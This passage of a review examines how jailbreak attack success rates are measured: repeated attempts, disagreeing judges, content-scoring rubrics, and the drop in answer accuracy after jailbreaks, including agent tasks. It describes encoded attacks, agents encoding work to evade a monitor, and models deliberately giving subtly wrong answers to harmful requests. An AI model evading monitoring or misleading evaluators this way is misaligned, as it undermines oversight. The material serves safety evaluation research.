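Researchers have to measure a surrogate consistently before they can check whether it predicts anything. Blood pressure readings taken with ordinary cuffs are comparable between hospitals, but attack success rates may not be comparable between research groups. Two groups that each report a rate of 60% may have used different requests, allowed different numbers of attempts and counted different answers as successes.

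### How testers compute the rate

A test begins with a list of harmful requests, often between 50 and a few hundred, and the judge marks every answer that the target model gives. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. The tester then combines the marks into one result per request. A common rule counts a request as broken if any of its answers succeeded:

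attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer ÷ all requests

This is a share of requests, not of attempts, so allowing more attempts raises it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 10% chance per attempt therefore scores 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty.

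The formula treats all requests as equally hard. Suppose instead that 10 requests out of 100 succeed every time and the other 90 never do. The success rate is still 10% with one attempt per request, and it stays at 10% with ten attempts or a thousand. A developer therefore can't infer from a single-attempt rate what a persistent attacker would achieve. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which would distinguish these two cases.

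Real attackers can usually try again, so a success rate over many attempts may describe the threat better than a single-attempt rate. But if only one of fifty answers is good, the judge in a test picks it out, while a real user would have to find it alone. That is easy if the other 49 are refusals, but if they are fluent and wrong, a novice has no obvious way to tell which answer to follow.

Many attacks come in several versions, and researchers often publish only the best one's result. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine versions of an automated-search attack on 100 requests to a small open model, Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 69% of the requests and the average version on 39.7%, but 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one version. For an encoding attack with 36 versions, the corresponding figures were 81%,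 16% and 100%. An attacker who tries every version can therefore succeed on more requests than one who only copies the best version from a paper.

Counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds also accumulates the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers as harmful. With 50 independent attempts per request, the test would count 64% of requests as broken. Such errors may account for some of the 100% success rate in the encoding experiment, since the judge there was a classifier that tends to flag too much.

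### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. They argue that a comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those quantities accurately.

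Testers can check the first condition only if they state what counts as success, what population the requests represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rates are often ambiguous and that released code often omits the calculation.

One paper reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. It sampled 392 answers per request with its own method and counted the attack as successful if the best answer succeeded, but sampled only one answer per request with the rival. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%, so the gap is little evidence of which method is better.

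Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers under each of the paper's settings for how the model picks its words. The single-answer rate stayed near 20% under almost all of them, but the best-of-49 rate rose under settings that made the answers more varied. Those settings lowered the chance of success for many requests while raising it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

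Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks beat simple repetition. A large earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts each, found that the best one scored 88% on a small Llama 2 model and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova's team sent the plain requests 50 times each, with a setting that varied the answers, and got 83%. This suggests that much of the best method's apparent success came from having 50 tries, though the judges were not identical, so it doesn't show that the method was worthless.

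A high attack success rate may also mean only that the models answered requests they had no reason to refuse. The same comparison used 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. With no attack, the tested models "successfully" answered between 31% and 52% of them, and more than 80% in some categories. One of the requests asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven.

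Even with identical requests and attempts, judge error can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If a share α of answers is truly harmful, the expected rate for single answers is

reported rate = (share of harmful answers flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α)

In one example, half of the answers from each of two systems are harmful, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. It flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, and 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones from the second. The reported attack success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this gap, even if the judge is checked to be equally accurate on both.

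### The same attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, tested how much such choices change the results. It ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the answers with three judges. The first looked for refusal phrases and counted a success if there were none. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a general language model following written scoring instructions. The table gives the share of the 150 combinations of request and model that each judge counted as successes.

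| | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Role-play attack | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion attack | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the lowest according to the third. The researchers read 50 of the translated exchanges with one model and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The other rows show that the judges differ in more than strictness, because the classifier counted far more successes than the model judge for translation and far fewer for role-play and persuasion.

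A ranking also reversed when researchers changed the number of attempts. On one model, an attack that automatically rewrites requests scored 64% and a role-play attack scored 32%. The role-play attack rose to 66% when it was allowed five answers instead of one, and the rewriting attack fell to 16% when it was cut from five parallel searches to one. Cutting the searches changed both how the rewriting attack searched and how many answers it got, so the result cannot separate the two effects.

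In the experiment with unchanged requests, the model answered each request 100 times. Checking for refusal phrases put the share of requests broken at 100%, the trained classifier put it at 80%, the model judge at 50%, and one author's informal reading at about 42%. Even the lowest figure is a safety concern, because the model had refused nearly all of these requests when asked once.

The study's models are small, the researchers ran the full experiment only once, and nobody had checked the model judge against human labels in this setting. That judge also helped write the prompts for some of the attacks. The size of the disagreements matters more than the exact percentages, and the disagreements are much too large to come from these weaknesses alone.

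### How often judges are wrong

When two judges disagree, only independent labels can show which one is mistaken. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 answers from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, each labelled by three people, to compare a classifier trained for that benchmark with three general models told to act as judges. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged.

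People labeled about 45% of the 596 answers harmful. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate each judge would have reported for the same answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

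The attack would appear to work more than half the time in a paper that used the first judge, but would look almost harmless in one that used the last.

Gao proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which turns the classifier's 53% into 44%, close to the human figure. This doesn't correct the rate from a judge that misses most of the harm. Dividing by recall as well would correct all four judges' rates to 45%, but only for these answers, because precision depends on how many answers are harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If it had the same error rates on a model that gave harmful answers only 2% of the time, the reported success rate would be about 18%, and almost nine in ten of those successes would be false alarms. The reported rate would probably be lower in practice, since plain refusals are easy to recognise, but it would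 still depend more on the judge the better protected the model is.

Gao's three model judges were small, and he did not tune their instructions. A better judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it passed as safe. Newer models also miss harmful answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten harmful answers that another safety judge had confidently passed, and both models caught only the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on answers that the other judge was unsure about, catching eight of nine harmful ones and wrongly flagging 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for GPT-4o-mini. These samples are small, but they suggest that strong judges are better at close calls than at catching harmful answers that weaker judges confidently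 pass.

Automated judges make more errors on some types of attack than on others. A constant error would be tolerable in a surrogate because it would affect every attack alike. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, tested seven automated judges on 35,508 answers to disguised requests. For one type of disguise, the judges caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe answers. That disguise was also one of the two types that drew unsafe answers most often, so an automated ranking could put one of the most effective attacks near the bottom.

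*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result, that four specialised judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The researchers compared the judges with 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five attacks. The HarmBench classifier, which was right on 90% of Gao's answers, was right on 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's. Part of the drop comes from how the researchers chose the answers. They labelled only those that another judge had already flagged, then balanced harmful and harmless ones, which left out the easy refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, which are the ones that decide whether an attack looks successful.

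In one comparison from the same study, a best-of-many attack, which draws thousands of answers and keeps the most harmful-looking one, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Having several judges vote did not help much, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

### Scoring the content of the answer

In 2024, the trouble with counting non-refusals led Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, to design a judge that scores content. They had tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge is a language model that follows a rubric. It decides whether the answer refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both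 ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with ratings of 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.625. A refusal gets zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing at all.

To validate the rubric, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate four models' answers to 60 requests under 17 jailbreak methods. They included one model with no safety training so that the sample would contain enough harmful answers. This gave 1,361 answers, each with a median human rating on the same scale from 0 to 1.

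| Judge | Average overstatement | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the attacks matched the human raters' ranking for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Checking for refusal phrases did worse than a random ordering would on average, because it gave high marks to attacks that produced nonsense. The rubric put the attacks in nearly the same order as the human raters but was less exact about how harmful an answer was. Its average error was 0.196 for answers that people rated above zero, so much of its accuracy came from recognising worthless answers.

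*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks each request into parts, as a teacher does when marking an exam. A language model splits the request into at most five questions and gives each a weight. Other models remove irrelevant sentences from the answer, match the rest to the questions and mark each part from 0 to 1. The total is the weighted sum of the marks, and anything above 0.25 counts as at least a partial success. On 400 answers labelled by three people, JADES matched their labels 98.5% of the time on whether the attack had worked at all, and 86.3% when the choice was between failure, partial success and full success.

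Chu and colleagues then re-scored earlier attacks on 100 requests. The table shows the results for one automated attack.

| Target model | Original judge | JADES, partial or full success | JADES, full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% | 49% | 6% |
| Vicuna | 89% | 57% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 69% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 10% |

GPT-4 looked the safest of the four models under the original judge, but the JADES scores show it is the easiest to get at least partial help from. Chu and colleagues' explanation is that stronger models tend to give more coherent and complete answers once an attack gets through. If they are right, a lenient judge overstates the danger from weak models more than from strong ones, and comparisons based on its scores could rank models in the wrong order.

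The last column probably understates full success, because JADES downgraded 41% of the answers that people had rated fully successful in the validation test. But even if the true figures were twice as high, most of the answers the original judge counted as successes would still be partial.

Any judge with safety training may refuse to process harmful text, and this problem also affected JADES. When Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for most of the steps, it refused so often that its agreement with the standard version of JADES fell sharply.

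### What a judge can know about correctness

The StrongREJECT rubric scores answers on whether they are convincing, not whether they are correct, so the salt protocol with the misplaced decimal point could get full marks. The human labels that researchers use to check judges can have the same weakness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers scored whether the model complied, and could mark code as harmful even if it would not run.

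Souly and colleagues chose requests that people without special training could check. Each of their 313 requests has a verifiable answer, and someone with internet access could write a good one within an hour. This makes the scores more trustworthy and avoids publishing dangerous information. However, a model can get a perfect score while giving an attacker almost no uplift over an hour of web searching.

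Letting an automated judge look up facts improves its accuracy to some extent. Chu and colleagues wrote 50 questions with short, definite answers taken from Wikipedia, and collected 200 answers from jailbroken models. People who compared these with the reference answers found that 72% contained no correct information. JADES, an automated judge, classified 85% of the answers correctly by itself, and 97% when it could search Wikipedia for each claim. So a capable model reading a confident answer will miss a fair number of errors that a reference source would reveal. But a judge can only look up what somebody has already published, and the answers that would matter most for uplift are hard to find.

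To check such answers, a tester can ask specialists, who are expensive and may disagree, or try the answers out. Computer code can often be tried out, but a laboratory procedure may take months, and trying a truly dangerous one would be unacceptable.

One could argue that these problems are reasons to improve the judges and keep the measure. Stricter rubrics have already removed many empty successes, and they are becoming more detailed. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) defines 14 kinds of harm and uses different criteria for each, since factual accuracy matters for instructions but hardly at all for hate speech. Its judge then scores how authentic and specific an answer is, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect, with weights based on expert opinion. On the paper's own dataset, the judge's decisions about whether a jailbreak occurred had an F1 score (which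 combines precision and recall) of 0.917, but this result doesn't validate its harm scores.

A rate based on a strict rubric is a better candidate for a surrogate than a count of non-refusals, because it measures whether the answer looks complete and, with fact-checking, whether it is correct. But these rubrics all score only the text, so the score doesn't depend on who reads it or what else they could have read. A full recipe for sourdough bread would score close to 1, even if it added nothing to what a cookbook provides. A short note with the one oven setting that a professional baker had failed to work out would score much lower as an answer to the same request, but it might save the baker weeks.

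## How good the answers are after a jailbreak

Judges have trouble telling whether a harmful answer is correct, so researchers can instead jailbreak a model and ask it harmless questions whose answers they already know. If the model gets fewer questions right under the jailbreak than without it, the attack has made the answers worse. The measured losses range from almost nothing to more than nine-tenths of a model's accuracy. This variation weakens the attack success rate as a surrogate more than a constant loss would, because the attack that draws the most answers may not draw the most correct ones.

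### Attacks on a willing model and on exam questions

Souly and colleagues found that many jailbroken answers were nearly worthless, and suspected that the attacks made the models less capable. They could not test this on a model with refusal training, because that training might also cause poor answers, so they ran two experiments in which it played no part.

In one experiment, they applied 37 attacks to their 313 forbidden requests and sent the results to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. Dolphin answers such requests even without an attack, so any difference between attacks had to come from their effect on answer quality. In the other, they applied attacks to 171 multiple-choice exam questions on a wide range of subjects and sent them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. They also measured how often each attack avoided a refusal from three models with ordinary safety training.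 In both experiments, the attacks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to produce worse answers.

They counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, which probably exaggerates this pattern. An attack that turns every answer into nonsense produces no such phrases and also ruins the exam score, so some of the "successful" attacks may have done little except confuse the models. Still, GPT-4o's lower exam scores are evidence of real damage, since grading a multiple-choice answer doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

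Two attacks were exceptions to the trade-off. Both use a second language model to rework the request, and Souly and colleagues singled them out as effective. The answers they produced scored highly on the study's rubric, but the rubric does not check correctness. In a later test that did, one of the two attacks reduced correctness more than any other attack.

### Making models refuse harmless questions

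In the exam experiment, GPT-4o had no refusal to overcome, so there was no real jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions and then attacked the models with jailbreaks. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 grade-school maths problems and competition maths problems at several levels of difficulty.

The researchers' simplest way to get refusals was to instruct the model not to answer questions on the topic, in a place where users could not change the instruction. With this instruction, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the grade-school maths problems. A second version of the model, which the researchers trained on examples of refusals, refused 95.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the refusals that Anthropic had built in. They had a language model rewrite the maths problems to be about bombs or drug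 trafficking while keeping the numbers the same, and Claude refused 92.8% of them.

Nikolić and colleagues then ran eight attacks and calculated three quantities for each:

success rate = P(the model gives an answer)

accuracy after the jailbreak = P(the answer is correct, given that the model answers)

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. If 47% of its answers are correct after a jailbreak, it has lost about half of its baseline accuracy, so the jailbreak tax is about 50%.

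The second formula leaves out refusals, so an attack does not appear to reduce accuracy merely because it often fails. But the questions a model answers under attack may be easier or harder than the full set used for the baseline. Comparing patients with the same value of a surrogate creates a similar problem in medical trials. With jailbreaks, the problem matters most when the attack seldom works. For example, one attack that filled the prompt with sample conversations hardly reduced accuracy in biology but got answers to fewer than 20% of the questions.

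Teaching a model to refuse maths might also make it worse at maths, which would produce a "tax" even if the attacks themselves did not reduce accuracy. To check, the researchers added an instruction that cancelled the ban, or trained the models to stop refusing. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level, so the models had not lost the ability. They also tested the altered models on other subjects. A small Llama trained to refuse maths scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before the training.

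A model might do worse on arithmetic about bombs just because the topic is unusual. To check for this, the researchers made another version about unicorns, potions and other things that rarely appear in maths problems. They kept a bomb problem only if the model could solve the unicorn version, and measured Claude's drop in accuracy against its score on the unicorn problems.

### Success rates and correct answers

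The most damaging attack reduced a model's accuracy in maths by 92%, leaving fewer than one answer in ten correct. Accuracy fell most under attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. The attack based on sample conversations mostly preserved accuracy in both maths and biology. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy from any attack was 26%.

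Across attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success rate and the tax. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. The researchers saw only a weak correlation in the 70-billion-parameter models they had trained to refuse. In biology, the most successful attacks on the largest Llama model showed a slight tendency to have the highest tax.

The jailbreak tax was about the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and it did not reliably increase with problem difficulty. The worst rewriting attack cut the model's accuracy by more than 80% on the hardest competition problems, but by even more on grade-school problems. One possible reason is that rewriting may change the question itself, which would spoil an easy problem as much as a hard one.

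The share of requests that end in a correct answer combines the success rate with the tax:

correct answers = success rate × baseline accuracy × (1 − tax)

This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a model has a baseline accuracy of 94%. Attack A gets past its refusals 95% of the time but has a tax of 90%, while attack B gets past them 40% of the time and has a tax of 5%.

| Out of 100 requests | Attack A | Attack B |
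|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5 | 60 |
| Answered wrongly | 86 | 4 |
| Answered correctly | 9 | 36 |

A benchmark that counted non-refusals would score attack A more than twice as high as attack B, even though attack A gives only a quarter as many correct answers. Attack A would give more correct answers than attack B only if its tax fell below 60%. Both attacks are invented, but Nikolić and colleagues measured taxes at both extremes.

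A wrong answer can also reduce a user's chance of success more than a refusal does. Suppose people succeed at a task 10% of the time with the internet alone, 50% of the time with a correct answer from the model, and 5% of the time with a wrong one, because they waste time following it. Overall success is about 9.3% with attack A and 24.1% with attack B. Users of attack A do slightly worse than they would with the internet alone, so its uplift is negative despite a 95% bypass rate, as in medicine's surrogate paradox.

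### Smaller losses in stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026) measured the jailbreak tax on newer models and found that it shrinks as models improve. The researchers collected 28 attacks, 19 of which encode the request. Most of the 28 came from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards, such as outside testers in Anthropic's bounty programme and specialists at the British and American government institutes.

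They applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, most of them about biology and laboratory work. The five models, all versions of Claude, ranged from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which they tested both normally and at its maximum reasoning setting. For each attack they tried ten ways of asking the question, such as requesting an explanation first or telling the model to criticise its own answer, and kept the best score. They scored the baseline, the models without a jailbreak, in the same way.

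On average across the 28 attacks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The table gives each model's accuracy without a jailbreak and its average accuracy under the attacks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
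| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning procedures | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The cloning benchmark accounts for most of Opus's average loss. The average loss over the other four is about 3.5%. Even on cloning, where the jailbreaks reduced Opus's accuracy by about a quarter, it did much better than Haiku without a jailbreak. The jailbroken Opus also beat the non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on all five benchmarks. Uplift depends on how good the answer is, so a very capable model can lose a large percentage of its accuracy and still help more than a weaker model could.

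Much of the difference between models comes from whether they can decode the request. In answers from three of the models to the graduate-level science questions, successful decoding and correct answers had a correlation of 0.793. Opus 4.5 could decode several messages that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks that did not encode the request considerably reduced Haiku's performance, but the loss was already below 10% for Sonnet 4, the next model up. For encoded attacks, the loss fell more gradually as the models improved.

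Attacks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce answer quality more (rank correlation 0.69). Once the researchers controlled for length, they found no detectable effect from how unusual the text was, which suggests that the loss comes from how much decoding the model has to do.

Jailbreaks also seem to damage reasoning more than memory. The researchers found that letting a model reason before answering raised its score by about 1 percentage point on the biosecurity knowledge benchmark and 25 points on the graduate-level science benchmark. Across the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 12.0% on the biosecurity benchmark and 21.8% on the science benchmark. A small mistake early in a chain of reasoning may spoil every later step, although the researchers did not test this explanation. The pattern could have other causes, since there were only five benchmarks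 and they differed in subject and length.

The strongest attack against Anthropic's deployed classifiers barely reduced the model's accuracy on these questions. Most of the other attacks no longer get past those classifiers, and some encoded ones that often do reduce accuracy by about a third. The average loss over 28 attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would lose, since that person would choose an attack that works and preserves most of the model's accuracy. The researchers conclude that developers should not rely on this loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe.

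If this pattern holds, the success rate becomes a better surrogate for comparing attacks on very capable models. An average loss of 7.7% is far below the 60% loss at which attack A would fall behind attack B. But the same trend makes it harder to compare models by their success rates. If half of all requests get past refusals on both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and accuracy matches the averages for graduate-level science, Haiku answers about 20% of all requests correctly and Opus about 44%.

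### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, while the Anthropic researchers found a large benefit from more capable ones. One reason may be the choice of attacks. Nikolić and colleagues saw the heaviest losses when a language model rewrote each prompt. They told that model to leave the question itself unchanged, but it may not always have done so. If it dropped a number from a maths problem, a better target model could not recover it. The Anthropic researchers used fixed templates and codes rather than a language model. A code keeps all the information in the question, so a sufficiently capable model can decode it.

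The Llama and Claude models also differ in more than size. The three Llama models belong to one generation, and the two larger ones scored almost the same on grade-school maths without a jailbreak, at 93.9% and 95.1%. The Claude models span several releases, and the best of them can reason at length before answering. Extra parameters may do little to help a larger Llama handle a confusing prompt, while newer training methods may help a lot.

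Multiple-choice questions also understate the loss. With four options, a model can get about 25% right by guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 79.2% in biology without a jailbreak, so an attack that reduced it to blind guessing would show a tax of only 68%. In free-form maths, a blind guess is almost never right, so the tax can approach 100%. On the Anthropic study's biosecurity questions, measuring only the accuracy above guessing raises Haiku 4.5's average loss from 33% to 47% and Opus 4.6's loss at maximum reasoning from about 2% to 3%, so the gap between the models remains.

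Another detail of the Anthropic study may have made the losses look smaller. Five of the ten ways of asking had two steps, and in the second the researchers gave the model the answer options in plain text. A model that had failed to decode the question could still choose the most plausible option. An attacker who wants a harmful answer has no list of options to give the model, so it could not guess in this way.

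These differences make it hard to say how much of the smaller tax is due to better models. Running the rewriting attacks on recent models, or the Anthropic study's attacks on several companies' models, could settle this. The Anthropic researchers expect the trend to hold for other model families, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication on another developer's frontier models.

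### When the model has to carry out a task

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools and take many steps without further instructions. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, found that jailbroken agents lost little of their ability. They wrote 110 malicious tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. In one malicious task, the agent had to find a supplier of forged passports and order one by email, while in the harmless version it had to report a lost passport to a consulate. The tools were simulated, and most of the score came from fixed checks, such as whether the agent had written to the right address.

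A single jailbreak reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the malicious tasks it then attempted, Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on harmless tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on malicious tasks and 89.9% on harmless ones. Some models rarely refused even without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2, for example, refused only 1.1% of the malicious requests and scored 82.2%.

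This result comes from one attack on easy tasks, each needing two to eight simulated tools that are simpler than real ones. It shows that a 2024 model could complete a short harmful task after a jailbreak without becoming noticeably less capable. It does not show whether the model could work through a long project.

The Anthropic researchers found a much larger drop in scores on harder tasks. They gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 thirty open-ended biology tasks that required it to search for information, use tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. Without a jailbreak it scored 58.6%. Nine attacks reduced that score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. Individual attacks reduced it by between 1.7% and 75.6%.

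*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* describes this experiment as preliminary. With the original encoded attacks, the agent decoded the request once and then worked in plain language, which a monitoring system could have read and blocked. The researchers therefore told the agent to keep its work encoded, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its steps, depending on the code. The performance loss might be smaller than 40% with an attack designed specifically for agents, or larger if the agent kept all its work encoded. If jailbreaks do reduce performance more on long tasks, a benchmark of single questions will overestimate how much a jailbreak helps with a project.

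### Retries and recognising the right answer

An attacker who gets a wrong answer can ask again. In the example with 94% baseline accuracy, attack A gives a correct answer to 8.9% of requests and attack B to 35.7%. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 61% chance of at least one correct answer with attack A and a 99% chance with attack B. With fifty attempts, attack A also reaches 99%, so even a large drop in accuracy may not stop a patient attacker.

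This calculation assumes that the user can recognise the correct answer. Ten attempts with attack A produce about nine or ten answers, of which only about one is correct. A user who cannot tell which and picks at random has a 9% chance of being right, however many times they ask. Ten attempts with attack B produce about four answers, and a random choice among them is right 89% of the time. Retries therefore help an expert who can check the answers much more than a novice, who gains mainly from an attack that keeps answers accurate.

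Experiments with retries usually give the user this expert help. Andriushchenko and colleagues let agents try each malicious task five times and kept the attempt that the grading program scored highest, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average from 65.1% to 79.7% and GPT-4o's from 70.7% to 83.7%. That may be fair for this kind of task, because a user can see whether the agent sent an email. Souly and colleagues found that no single attack averaged more than 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1 for any of three models, but that choosing the best attack for each request gave averages of 0.95 or higher. The judge chose the answers that looked most specific and convincing.

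A user without expertise might do the same, and convincing answers can be wrong. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, the correct answer to a problem about payment for shipments was 20 kilograms. The model solved the harmless version correctly. After a jailbreak, it explained its working in detail but applied some pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7.

The taxonomy in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates answers that are irrelevant or unhelpful from answers that try to help but are factually wrong or unworkable. A novice can dismiss an irrelevant answer at a glance, but may not discover that an answer is wrong until after spending time and materials on it.

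*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 154 answers that models had written after choosing to mislead the user instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, with the StrongREJECT rubric accepting the most. Letting a model judge search the web made almost no difference. Nobody checked each answer independently, so some may have been more accurate than the model intended.

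They also took 137 ordinary how-to guides and rearranged the steps into an order that could not work. The StrongREJECT rubric changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted in their original order. A method that Wu and colleagues designed to check the order of steps changed its verdict on 61%.

Novices may do better than these judges at some tasks and worse at others. They can run code to see whether it works, and they may notice that one step needs something from a later step. They can also ask the same question several times and trust the most common answer. That helps if the errors are random, but an attack that has changed the question can produce the same wrong answer every time. When a laboratory procedure fails, novices may not be able to tell whether the instructions or their own technique was at fault.

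### From exam questions to harmful requests

The two main studies of the jailbreak tax use harmless questions with known answers, mostly multiple-choice, to estimate what would happen with harmful requests. The Anthropic researchers state that they assume the loss carries over, but it could be larger or smaller for harmful requests.

A person who wants to cause harm usually needs a procedure, and writing a complete procedure is harder than choosing one of four options. In a sample of 322 multi-step answers from jailbreak benchmarks, Wu and colleagues classified about 95% of the requests as seeking instructions rather than facts. A model that can pick the correct enzyme from a list may still leave out a temperature or put two steps in the wrong order when it writes the procedure. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate the loss in answer quality after a jailbreak.

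Models may also deliberately give worse answers to harmful requests. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to such requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors or are otherwise harmless in practice. More capable models are better at this, although the tendency varies unpredictably even within a model family. A test with harmless questions would miss this effect, because it is a response to harmful requests. The maths problems about bombs come closer to testing for it, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. But each answer is only a number, and the 26% loss could come from confusion as easily as from deliberate error.

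However, many harmful requests still work after changes that would ruin a maths problem. A model can still write a threatening letter after an attack rewrites the request, but it can't correctly solve a word problem if the rewrite drops a number it needs. This may partly explain why the same rewriting attack did so well under the StrongREJECT rubric and so badly on grade-school maths. A tax of 92% in maths may therefore overstate the loss on requests that don't depend on exact details.

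Wu and colleagues directly checked samples of harmful multi-step answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four existing datasets. Their method splits each answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, checks their order, and scores to what extent someone could reach the stated goal by following the procedure.

| Dataset | Answers labelled successful | Still successful after checking | Rejected |
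|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 35% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |

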